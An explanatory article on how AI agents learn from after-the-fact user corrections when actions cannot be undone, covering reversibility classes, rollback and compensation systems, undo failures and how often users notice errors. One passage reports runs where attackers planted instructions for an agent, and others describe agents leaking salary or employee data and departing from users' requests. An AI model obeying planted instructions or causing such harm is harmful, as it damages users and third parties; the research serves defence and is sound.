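# Learning from after-the-fact correction when some actions cannot be undone

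## What a correction can do after an agent has acted

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running code, changing files, sending messages, filling in order forms or moving a robot arm. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a similar definition, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions software engineering, customer service, online purchases and robotic control among agents' current jobs. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent's wrong action changes something outside the conversation, and the user often finds out only later.

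After-the-fact correction is anything a user says or does, once an agent has acted, to show that the action was wrong or to put it right. A user may complain in the chat, rewrite the agent's draft, click undo, ask a shop for a refund, or take over and finish the job by hand. Such corrections are unusually well recorded for coding agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. It sorted pushback, meaning messages in which a user objects to what the agent has done, into corrections, rejections and failure reports, and counted interruptions separately. Developers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, interrupted it or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) adds redirection, where the user changes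 the approach because of what the agent did. Developers who publish their logs are early adopters and may not be typical, but for them objecting afterwards was a normal way of steering an agent.

### Repair and lesson

A correction can provide repair, which restores or makes up for what the action damaged, and a lesson, which changes what the agent does in later cases. Often it provides both. When a user rewrites an agent's clumsy email, the user gets a good email to send, and developers can train the model to prefer the rewritten version to its own. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses this training method, among others.

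A correction can also change what an agent does now without changing what it does later. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) made this point about robots in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. Someone who pushes a robot arm away wants it to move now, but the push is also evidence about where the arm should go in general. Similarly, switching a robot off in a panic stops one accident and gives the robot evidence about similar accidents. They observed that most earlier research on physical corrections changed the robot's path but not its reward function, the score by which it ranks possible courses of action. Such a robot gives way when a person pushes it, but makes the same approach the next day.

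*Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an experiment with agents that learn through a memory while the underlying model stays fixed. After a failed task, the agent receives the verified sequence of actions that would have solved it. This correction arrives only once, when the task is already over, so it can help with the next task but can't fix the failed one.

Undoing an agent's action can repair the damage without teaching the agent anything. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates the state of the outside world from the agent's context, which is the running text of instructions, results and notes that it works from. A system can always return the context to an earlier point, but it can only partly do the same with the world. Suppose an agent deletes a file, and the system performs a complete rollback, returning both the world and the context to an earlier saved state.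 The file is restored, but the agent has the same instructions as before and no reason to act differently, so it may well delete the file again. The method that Zhai and colleagues propose therefore adds the user's objection to the task description before the agent carries on.

### Three classes of action

How much a correction can repair depends on the action. An action is exactly reversible if a known inverse or a saved copy can fully restore what it changed. It is compensable if nobody can restore things exactly but someone can make up for the damage with some effort or expense. It is irreversible if it has no inverse and no acceptable compensation. Zhai and colleagues use nearly the same classes, and so does *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026), which applies them to agents that operate ordinary apps through the screen. Both borrow from 1980s database research on long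 transactions that failed halfway. Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, need no repair.

| | Purchase | Deletion | Physical action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly reversible | Putting the wrong item in a shopping basket, before ordering | Moving a file to the trash | Setting an empty box on the wrong shelf |
| Compensable | Booking a ticket that the seller will cancel for a fee | Deleting a chart that a colleague can redraw from the data | Breaking a mug that the shop still sells |
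| Irreversible | Making a payment that has settled and that the recipient will not return | Deleting the only copy of a set of photographs | Breaking an heirloom beyond restoring |

The basket is a slightly strained example because nobody has bought anything yet. Once an order has gone out, a purchase usually starts in the compensable row at best.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the party restoring it must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. These conditions can lapse. The undo window is the time after an action during which someone can still reverse it or compensate for it, and an action can move down the table as the window closes. For example, a ticket may be free to cancel today, cost a fee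 to cancel tomorrow and be worth nothing after departure. Real actions are also harder to classify than the table suggests. Zhai and colleagues count an email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi classify deliberately delivering content to outsiders as irreversible.

Irreversible actions seem to be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) and estimated that 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude, Anthropic's model, classified the calls, and Anthropic could not tell which actions were real and which were simulated. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, so the rate could be quite different for agents that mostly shop or handle correspondence.

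### Learning from feedback, and what it takes for granted

An agent that learns from feedback starts out unsure what its user wants and treats the user's reactions as evidence. Jeon and colleagues model every reaction as a choice among options, some of them unstated. For example, a person beside a robot can switch it off, which stops it there, or do nothing, which lets it carry on as planned. A robot that is switched off can therefore infer that the person preferred that it stop. People make mistakes, so the model treats the choice as probabilistic. A person picks option *c* with probability proportional to exp(β·*r*(*c*)), where *r*(*c*) is the reward of the course of events that *c* leads to and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to reward functions under which the observed choice was likely.

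Suppose an agent has thrown away an old draft and thinks it equally likely that the user wants such drafts kept or discarded. The user can restore the draft or leave it discarded. Restoring it has the higher reward if the user wants drafts kept, and leaving it has the higher reward if not. Suppose also that β times the difference in reward is 2 in both cases. Then a user who wants drafts kept restores this one with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, and a user who wants them discarded restores it with probability about 0.12. If the user restores the draft, the agent's belief that the user wants drafts kept rises from 50% to 88%.

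This calculation does not depend on whether the draft can be recovered. If the agent had destroyed it and the user had complained, the complaint would express the same preference between the same two outcomes, so the agent could learn as much from it even though one of those outcomes was no longer possible. The calculation also has no term for the harm that led to the correction.

Corrections of this kind are hard to replace because an agent with an out-of-date note about a user's tastes is confident and has no reason to ask before acting. It learns of the change only when the user objects. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, studied agents that fetch objects and shop for simulated users whose tastes change. They proved that an agent that updates after its first error makes about one mistake per change of taste, while an agent that ignores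 such corrections makes mistakes in proportion to the number of tasks. In their household test, after the simulated users had changed, agents that had learned only from corrections chose correctly 68.3% of the time, compared with 44.8% for agents with no memory and 35.7% for agents that had learned only by asking beforehand.

This is a good result for learning, but the agent makes one mistake per change. A Coke in place of a Sprite is a minor mistake, but Liang and colleagues score every wrong action as 1 and every right one as 0, so the wrong drink counts as much as a broken heirloom would. The work on user edits has a finer measure, the amount of editing the user must do to make up for the agent's deficiencies. That suits a draft, but it doesn't measure damage that editing can't repair.

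The wider theory makes a similar assumption. It usually judges a learner by its regret, the gap between its performance and that of some reference policy, and the usual aim is for average regret per task to shrink towards zero. Consider an agent that makes 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 tasks and 1,000 in its first million. Its error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.1%, which counts as success by this measure, though the number of mistakes has grown tenfold. This is reasonable if each mistake does limited harm and the agent can do just as well afterwards as if it had never made it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake is too harmful. Some models rule out actions with permanent effects, and others return the learner to a starting position after each episode. Outside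 the laboratory, the learner may have no way to return. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot compensate for a crash by driving superbly later.

Losses that cannot be undone do not average out over many tasks. If each task carries a 0.1% chance of one, the chance of getting through 1,000 tasks without any is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. For this reason, Plaut, Zhu and Russell multiply the chances of avoiding disaster at each step instead of adding up rewards, as ordinary theory does. By that standard, no guarantee is possible for an agent that learns only by trial and error. Who bears the loss also matters. A company may spread one destroyed file over a million tasks and consider the loss negligible, but the user who lost the file cannot, and the agent's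 better behaviour afterwards may mostly benefit other people.

### An hour after tidying a folder

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder. The agent moves an old budget to the trash. It condenses interview notes and saves the short version over the original. It also finds a salary list marked for Martin in accounts and emails it to a different Martin, who works for a supplier. An hour later the user sees what has happened and objects to all three actions in one message.

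The budget is the easy case because the trash still holds a complete copy, the agent can move it back, and nobody outside has seen anything. The user's objection therefore lets the agent undo all the damage except the hour in which the file was missing. The agent learns only that the user wanted this file. It cannot tell whether that was because the file was a budget, because it was recent, or because someone had asked for it that morning. If the user had dragged the file out of the trash without writing to the agent, the repair would have been just as good, but the agent might have learned nothing.

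The hour matters more with the notes. The program that might have undone the changes has closed, and there is no backup. The user finds a week-old copy attached to an earlier email and spends the evening rewriting the missing parts from memory. The overwriting is therefore compensable, though the user loses an evening and some detail. Without the old email, it would probably have been irreversible. The agent can learn something more useful from this objection than from the one about the budget, namely to keep a copy before saving over a file. That rule holds for nearly any user and file, and it doesn't depend on guessing anyone's taste.

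The disclosure of the salary list cannot be undone, because the other Martin has read it. A second email can apologise and ask him to delete the attachment, which may limit what happens next, but it cannot make him forget his customer's salaries. Still, this part of the objection may teach the agent the most. The agent should learn to check recipients against the address book, treat salary data as sensitive, and perhaps not send anything when asked to tidy. It could also learn too narrow a lesson and only avoid emailing this Martin. Even if it learns the right one, the user's colleagues have still lost their privacy.

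The agent could have learned most of that lesson with less harm. If it had asked for confirmation, which is the user's approval of a proposed action before the agent carries it out, the user would have seen the wrong address while the list was still in the folder. A copy of the notes saved beforehand would have made the overwriting exactly reversible. But an agent that asks before every step and copies everything is slow and tiresome, and an objection an hour later was good enough for the budget in the trash. Designers must therefore decide which actions need only correction and what to add for the rest.

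## How actions are undone, and where undo stops

The simplest way to undo an action is to restore a copy saved beforehand. An agent about to overwrite interview notes can save the old file first, then put it back if the user objects, without working out what the edit changed. A system can also stage a group of changes and drop them all together if something goes wrong. *Cordon* (2026) timed this in scripted trials on files and reports a median rollback time of 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials, so speed is not much of an obstacle, at least for files on one machine.

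Some actions can be undone without a copy because they have an inverse operation. The agent can delete a file it created, move a file back out of the trash or switch a setting back on, provided it remembers what it did. Overwriting a file has no such inverse, because the agent can't recover the old contents from the new file.

If there is neither a copy nor an inverse, the agent has to take a new action that makes up for the old one. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) worked out how to organise this for databases in *Sagas*. A transaction is a group of database operations that normally takes effect completely or not at all, and long transactions can hold up shorter ones. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, and letting other transactions run in between. If the saga cannot finish, the database runs compensating transactions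 to make up for the part already done.

Systems usually undo steps in reverse order because later steps tend to depend on earlier ones. An agent that has opened an account with a supplier and placed an order through it must cancel the order before closing the account. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for software developers, recommends recording how to undo each step while carrying it out. According to the guide, exact reverse order is not always necessary, and some undo steps may run in parallel.

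Compensation aims for a state that makes sense, which may differ from the state that would exist if the original action had never happened. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop. By then the sale may have caused the shop to order new stock and to put the customer on its mailing list. A strict undo would have to reverse everything that followed from the sale, directly or indirectly, while compensation leaves the dependent work alone. The shop's policy determines whether the customer gets cash or store credit and whether the shop cancels its order. Korth and colleagues also wanted a remedy for transactions that completed without error but that someone later found to be mistaken, which is also the situation of a user who objects an hour after an agent has finished.

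Several research systems apply these methods to AI agents. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines an agent's run as a unit that takes effect only if it meets the task's conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls back the run's effects or compensates for them. *POLAR* (2026), which proposes a way to judge reversibility before an agent acts, describes two earlier designs. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step when it builds the workflow, and runs these actions in reverse order if the workflow fails. STRATUS has a separate undo agent that keeps a stack of the actions taken. These designs mostly deal with failures the system can detect before it accepts the run as finished, but many users object only afterwards.

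A compensating action can also fail. Korth and colleagues required that a compensation, once started, must complete. A database can enforce that rule on its own data, but an agent that cancels a hotel room through the hotel's website cannot guarantee that the cancellation will complete. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a compensation is a separate operation with its own permissions, dependencies and failures. The agent may not know whether there is anything to compensate for, because a web service can return an error message even when the request took effect. If the agent assumes that a booking failed when it went through, it may book a second room.

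The agent may also choose the wrong compensation. SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the compensating operation and its inputs, and *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that the model can hallucinate either, so the agent might cancel the wrong reservation. When several agents work on the same data, undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) discusses. Its architecture requires a compensation for every action with side effects, which the paper identifies as the requirement that current software is furthest from meeting.

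There is little research on this subject. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works related to agents that carry memories, permissions and commitments from one session to the next. Only 27 of the works offered any rollback mechanism.

### How many tools have a real undo

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record, the authority to write it back, and no outsider involved. An action can meet one of these and fail the others. Suppose an agent removes a colleague's access to a shared drive. The log may show exactly what access the colleague had, but if only an administrator can grant it again, neither the agent nor its user can undo the removal.

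Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 real tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside software. They sorted the tools into five classes. Three correspond to exactly reversible, compensable and irreversible actions. The fourth holds tools that change nothing, and the fifth holds tools whose effects take a human, an outside process or unlimited effort to recover from. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them.

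| Class | Tools in the registry | Tools rated in the review | Ratings that matched the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 333 | 34 | 28 |
| Exactly reversible | 31 | 31 | 1 |
| Compensable | 18 | 16 | 5 |
| Hard to recover | 39 | 33 | 11 |
| Irreversible | 115 | 34 | 30 |

The registry lists 31 of the 203 tools that change anything as exactly reversible and 115 as irreversible. That irreversible share is much larger than the 0.8% of tool calls that Anthropic estimated to be irreversible, but Anthropic's figure counts every call, and an agent may call a file reader thousands of times and a payment tool once.

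The review matched the registry for 75 of the 148 tools. Sufi rated 67 of the others as harder to undo and six as easier. Of the 31 tools the registry classed as exactly reversible, Sufi moved 30, with 15 going to compensable, ten to hard to recover and five to irreversible. The differences arose partly from assumptions about whether an outsider might see the change and who could carry out the recovery. Sufi is a co-author and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them, so the review was not an independent check. It still suggests that people should check the claim "this can be undone" for each tool, and that a first guess is more likely to be too optimistic than too cautious.

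MCP tools can already carry labels that indicate whether a tool only reads, may destroy something, or reaches the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own classes and could compare them with the registry for 481 tools. The two disagreed on 118, about a quarter. No combination of labels means "compensable", so every tool the registry lists as compensable ended up in a different class. The disagreements matter most when they change whether an agent asks first. If agents had to ask before any action that was not exactly reversible or harmless, 20 tools would need approval under the registry but not under the labels, and 41 would need it under the labels but not under the registry. The registry is itself a draft, so these disagreements don't prove that the labels are wrong.

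Waghmare and Sufi tested whether an agent that knows which actions it can undo would need to ask for approval less often. They took 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, and counted the points at which different rules would have made it stop and ask. In the 1,209 ordinary runs, their system would have required 1,904 approvals, slightly more than the 1,895 required by a crude rule of asking before every action that writes anything. Most of these runs came from simulated customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies, where few changes can be reversed privately and exactly, so the system's finer classification of actions exempted few of them. Adding saved copies for suitable files removed one request for approval.

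The system did better in runs where an attacker had planted instructions for the agent. Waghmare and Sufi could identify the harmful action in 29 cases. The system stopped all 29, and the crude rule stopped 18. The system stopped the other 11 because it treated visiting a web page as a possible way to leak data, so they are evidence more about disclosure than about undo.

### Restoring the past can erase later work

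Suppose an agent rewrites a paragraph in a shared report, a colleague then improves another paragraph, and the user later objects to the agent's edit. If the agent restores the copy it saved before its edit, it also erases the colleague's work. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this situation with small text files. They compared restoring the whole saved copy, restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, and using a three-way merge. The merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to remove only the agent's changes.

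| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edited the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

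Each result held for all four files tested. When the cautious methods leave the file alone, the agent's mistake stays in it until a person resolves the conflict. The whole-copy method always passes the obvious test of whether the file matches its earlier state, but a better test would also check whether later legitimate changes have survived.

The same problem appeared in SQLite, a small database system. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and deleting the table restored the database to its starting state but destroyed the row. In Git, a version-control system, the agent made a commit (a saved set of changes), and a colleague then made another. The command for stepping back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch instead of the agent's, although the colleague's file stayed on disk. Both undo procedures are correct if nobody else has changed anything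 since the agent acted.

Other undo failures happened without a colleague's involvement. When the agent committed in the middle of a merge, the documented undo restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way. Deleting one kind of SQLite table left an empty internal table behind. An update to existing rows had already taken effect by the time the tool reported back, so the database's rollback command had nothing to roll back. If the old values had been saved, a conditional update could still restore a row without affecting changes to other rows, and it made no change if someone had modified that row since.

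In the browser experiment, Waghmare and Sufi typed a draft into a web page, closed the tab and tried to get the text back. Reopening the closed tab restored text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in an unsaved rich editor, the kind with formatting buttons, was lost in all three. If the page had saved every keystroke locally, the full text came back in all three, even when they opened the address afresh. The Safari tests used a different method from the others, so the browser may not explain the difference. The class of the same action therefore depended on how the page stored its text and how someone tried to recover it, and an agent may never see those details.

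Waghmare and Sufi picked these cases to check particular claims about undo, and they ran them on test files with one writer at a time, so the results do not measure how often undo fails in everyday use. The results do show why after-the-fact correction works less well when it is delayed. The longer a user takes to object, the more time others have to build on the mistake, and the less useful a saved copy becomes.

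### Deciding how far to go back

An objection often concerns one step in a long task, and the system then has to decide how much of the task to undo. Zhai and colleagues studied what they call revisions, which are objections and changes of mind that arrive while the agent is still working. Their algorithm, the Revision Absorber, keeps a list of the agent's actions labelled by class. When a revision arrives, the algorithm does the following:

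1. It scans the list from the oldest action onwards, looking only at compensable and irreversible actions. For each of these, a language model judges whether the action still fits the revised request, and the scan stops at the first one that does not.
2. It sets the rollback point just before that action. If every action still fits, it rolls nothing back.
3. It goes through all the actions after the rollback point. It runs the inverse of each exactly reversible action and compensates for each compensable one. Irreversible actions go to a separate fallback routine.
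4. It cuts the agent's context back to the rollback point, adds the revision to the request and has the agent plan the remaining steps from the world as it now is.

Suppose an agent is organising a dinner. It searches for venues, drafts a budget and emails the guests a proposal for an indoor meal. The user then decides on an outdoor barbecue. The algorithm keeps the searches and the draft budget, sends the guests a correction and plans again from there. If the agent had also ordered flowers after sending the email, the algorithm would cancel them, even if they would suit a barbecue, because it undoes everything after the first action that conflicts with the new plan.

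As printed, the algorithm runs step 3 from the oldest action to the newest, the opposite of the usual order for sagas. That could cause problems when later actions depend on earlier ones. If the agent created a folder and then put a file in it, the algorithm would try to delete the folder first.

Zhai and colleagues support the method with two formal results. The first is a proposition about the cost of each action that conflicts with a revision. The cost is zero for an action that changed nothing. For an exactly reversible action, it is the cost of the inverse, which is usually small. A compensable action has a cost above zero that no algorithm can avoid, and an irreversible one makes it impossible to satisfy the revised request in full. These results follow directly from the definitions. An irreversible action, for example, is defined as one that nothing acceptable can make up for. The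 proposition therefore doesn't show how many actions are irreversible or how large the cost of compensation is. In practice, it is useful for directing attention to the tools. A better model cannot recall a settled payment, but a designer can add a cancellation function or put the payment last.

They also define a task's reversibility ratio, ρ, as the share of its tools that are read-only or exactly reversible, and infer that a run of *n* actions will contain on average at least (1 − ρ)·*n* actions that cause some unavoidable loss. That would follow if agents used every tool equally often, but the gap between the registry's count of irreversible tools and Anthropic's count of irreversible calls suggests that they probably do not.

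The second result is a theorem about where to roll back to. A revision's cost is the cost of compensation plus the cost of the discarded work. The theorem assumes that rolling back further never reduces either cost. It also assumes that the part of the run the agent keeps is acceptable exactly when every compensable or irreversible action in it fits the revised request. Any rollback point before the first conflict is then permitted, and no permitted point has a lower cost than the latest one.

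This argument depends heavily on its assumptions. The draft budget in the example is exactly reversible, so the algorithm leaves it in place even though it lists the price of an indoor venue. The agent has to notice this when it plans again. Going back further can also be cheaper, for instance if cancelling a whole travel package costs less than cancelling one part of it. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge such discounts as an exception and did not see any in their benchmark.

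That benchmark, StreamBench, has three tasks of 12 to 15 steps: planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report. In the main test, an agent based on DeepSeek-V3 completed 1,008 runs, and another model scored the results from 1 to 5 against the revised request. An agent that knew about the revision from the start scored 3.79. Compensating for everything and starting again scored 3.17, and the Revision Absorber scored 3.07, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An agent that received the revision and carried on scored 2.78, and one that ignored it scored 1.99. The Absorber threw away an average of 0.78 steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again.

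Much of the large saving in steps comes from the set-up. The revision always arrived immediately after the first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted that action, so the Absorber never had more than about one step to undo. The evidence for a gain in quality is weaker. When Zhai and colleagues split the results into four levels of reversibility ratio, there was only one level at which the Absorber beat the agent that simply carried on. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the Absorber scored 2.07, about the same as ignoring the user (2.08) and below starting again (2.48). The tools were also simulated, so the results don't show how often a real hotel would refuse a cancellation.

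Another test in the same paper comes closer to after-the-fact correction. It used a scripted stand-in for the language model and varied when the revision arrived. When the revision came only after all the compensable and irreversible actions, every method scored between 2.89 and 3.11, so how the system chose its rollback point made little difference.

### Choosing among possible repairs

So far, repair has meant returning to an earlier state, or as close to it as possible. After a serious accident, there may be several ways to limit the damage, and people can disagree about which is best. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that installs a software update that attackers have secretly tampered with. The agent could cut the network connection and stop the malicious program, restore a backup, or wipe the computer and change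 every password. The quickest repair may leave some of the attackers' changes in place, and the most thorough one destroys the most work.

Li and colleagues first asked 20 people with programming skills to compare recovery plans and explain their choices. They identified eight qualities that people valued, including speed, thoroughness, focus on the core problem, avoidance of new harm, and prevention of a repeat. They then collected 1,130 comparisons between pairs of plans. Overall, people preferred quick, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough or long-term solutions. This suggests that the plan people like best after an accident may do little to prevent another.

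Two people rated each of 130 pairs of plans, and they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.15 (0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Li and colleagues take this as evidence of real differences in values. It may also reflect the difficulty of judging two long plans for an imaginary accident, and we can't tell which from kappa alone. Either way, a system trained on the pooled answers learns an average preference, which may not be what a particular user wants.

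Li and colleagues used the comparisons to train a small model that scores recovery plans. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposes ten plans, the small model picks one, and the agent carries it out. They tested the system on BackBench, a set of 50 tasks that each begin after an agent has done harm on a Linux desktop. In one task, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data to a company's general chat channel instead of the private accounting channel. To recover well, the agent should delete the message, check who still has access, repost the file in the right channel and tell the people concerned. Those steps stop further exposure, but they can't reverse the exposure to colleagues who have already read the data.

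Human judges compared complete recoveries, and Li and colleagues converted their choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The system with the trained model scored 120 points above Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone, so judges would prefer its recovery about 67% of the time. A version that chose plans with written criteria instead of a trained model scored 75 points above Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, which corresponds to a preference rate of about 61%. These are clear improvements, but the ratings measure only which of two recoveries people preferred, and both could have left much of the damage in place. Li and colleagues accept that some harm is irreversible and that recovery can then only limit its consequences.

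The study also assumes that something has already detected the harm. In after-the-fact correction, the user usually detects it, and may do so late or not at all. Even an agent that recovers well from leaks needs someone to notice that data went to the wrong channel, and more people may read the data in the meantime.

### Returning to an earlier state with the lesson intact

An agent may repeat its mistake if both the world and its context are restored, as with the deleted file described earlier. Newer systems restore both but keep a note about the failed attempt. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and the files in its working folder together each time the model makes a decision. An agent that believes it is stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint and write down what it has learned, such as which approach failed and what to try instead. The system then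 restores that checkpoint, inserts the note and lets the agent continue.

Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 long engineering tasks. After each submission, the agent received automatic feedback on the first requirement it had not met. An agent based on GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks when it could only continue from its current state, and 87.8% with AgentRewind. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, the improvement was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

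They also removed parts of the system one at a time. Success fell to 51.2% without the note and to 43.9% without restoring the files, both worse than the 62.2% for an agent that never rewinds. The second figure is probably so low because the agent's context returns to a point before its changes, while the folder still contains them. Restoring the files but not the context gave 65.9%, only slightly better than never rewinding.

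Zhuang and colleagues tested the full combination on a task in which an agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and catalogue a set of files. Six of the files were deliberately broken because the tests needed them that way. The agent ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, and the program overwrote the six broken files with valid ones. An agent that carried on made new broken files that did not match the originals. An agent that started over each time recovered the originals but lost its repairs to the library, and it failed in 26 attempts. AgentRewind returned the agent to the moment before it ran the program, with its repairs and the original files intact and a note about the setting. The agent then met all ten requirements.

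It is hard to decide what the note should contain, because a rollback makes some of the agent's knowledge false. Suppose an agent in a simulated house picks up a key, opens a drawer and finds it empty, and the system then rolls back to the start. The agent no longer has the key, but the drawer is still empty, unless the agent emptied it. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) therefore keep facts about the environment, a history of earlier attempts and an analysis of the latest failure in the note, and leave out any claim about the agent's present situation. If an observation depended on an action that the rollback has undone, the agent should check it again. Their system also reviews the agent's progress at intervals, in case the agent has not noticed that it is stuck. When it rolls back, it aims for the latest checkpoint at which the cause of the failure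 is absent, which is close to the rule of Zhai and colleagues.

Yu and colleagues tested the system with three language models on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require tools. Its average success rate beat the best competing method's by 3.09, 6.57 and 3.04 percentage points, depending on the model. On the science tasks, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 67.89% of the time as an ordinary agent, 69.37% with rollback alone, 70.48% with notes alone and 76.75% with both. The gain from using both was about twice the sum of the separate gains. However, a simulated experiment is a favourable case for rollback because the computer can restore every beaker and thermometer exactly.

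These systems carry a lesson from one attempt to the next within the same task, but the experiments don't test whether the agent would behave better in a new task a week later. The systems can also undo only some actions. AgentRewind restores the files in the agent's working folder but cannot undo network requests or the effects of calls to outside services.

A rollback can cause new harm when some effects cannot be undone. Suppose an agent pays a supplier, gets stuck on the paperwork and rewinds to a point before the payment. Its restored context has no record of the payment, but the supplier has the money, and the agent may pay again. Waghmare and Sufi mention ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects and uses that record to limit what an agent may retry after a rollback. The agent's note therefore needs to list what the rollback could not undo as well as what went wrong.

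## What users' corrections record and what they miss

An agent can write a note about an error only if it knows the error happened, and after the fact it usually learns this from its user. The coverage, delay and content of users' corrections therefore limit what the agent can learn. Coverage is the share of errors that users notice and report. Delay is the time between an error and the moment a correction can change the agent's behaviour. Content is the information about the error that the correction contains.

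Suppose an agent files a company's invoices and puts every invoice from one supplier under the wrong project. If nobody opens that project, the agent gets no correction. If the bookkeeper looks only at the end of the month, the agent will have misfiled a month of the supplier's invoices by then. If the bookkeeper writes "this is a mess", the agent still has to work out which invoices are wrong and why.

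### Which errors users report

In the September 2026 version of SWE-chat, developers using Claude Code pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in 4.5%. Baumann and colleagues also count a change of mind as pushback, so these figures are not error rates. A developer who decides to skip the tests after all is counted the same way as one whose program has crashed. A small language model assigned the labels. On 100 messages that people had also labelled, it was right 79% of the time about whether a message was pushback.

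A stricter definition gives a much lower figure. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. Developers had published 14,789 of the sessions with the logging tool SpecStory, and the other 5,785 came from an earlier release of SWE-chat. GPT-5.4 read each session and listed episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant and the developer objected. A second pass removed episodes that the quoted messages did not support, leaving 16,118 of the original 29,896 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine.

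Tang and colleagues found about five episodes per 100 turns in command-line sessions, most of which came from SWE-chat, while Baumann and colleagues found pushback in about 46 of every 100 turns. The samples differ somewhat, but much of the gap probably comes from how each team counted. One episode can include several messages, and Tang and colleagues told the model to ignore anything that had not materially delayed the developer.

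Both counts leave out corrections that a developer makes without writing to the agent, such as clicking undo, fixing a line by hand or abandoning the session. Tang and colleagues excluded these because the chat logs don't show them, and they warn that the omission affects some errors more than others. A developer will probably complain if the agent ignores an explicit instruction, but a small bug is often quicker to fix than to describe.

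The code provides a second record. Baumann and colleagues compared the lines that agents wrote with the lines that developers later committed, in sessions where they could match the two, and found that 59.4% survived. Developers deleted about 30%, and they or the agent rewrote the rest. When the researchers checked 100 deletions by hand, 92 of the deleted pieces had not returned in any form. But the code doesn't show why developers deleted a line, and they may have dropped some lines because they were part of a successful experiment that had served its purpose.

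Some failures are missing from the dataset because a developer who abandons everything the agent produced has nothing to commit, and the log is then not saved. A language model scored the recorded sessions for success, and the average was 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculated that if 20% of all sessions were missing for this reason and deserved a score of zero, the average would fall to 58.6.

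Errors that nobody notices are even harder to count, but SWE-chat provides a hint from an automated scan for security flaws. The scanner found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines where agents had written practically all the committed code, compared with 0.15 where people and agents had shared the work and 0.12 where people had written everything. Yet developers pushed back at about the same rate in all three groups. They may have objected to other things, but the rate of their objections did not reflect that the agent-written code had three to four times as many flaws per line.

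In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found a failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the failed conversations the user gave no sign that anything was wrong, in 12% the failure was plainly visible, and 9% were mixed. Many of the users who gave no sign had sent only one message, so they had no later turn to complain in. In longer conversations, users gave no sign of a problem in half of the failures, which is probably the fairer figure to compare with agents.

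Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were again invisible. But each of these exchanges ended with the model's answer, so the high share of invisible failures is weak evidence of what users would have missed. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where people can run the code and see it break. Users' corrections therefore probably record a larger share of failures for coding agents than for agents that book travel or handle correspondence.

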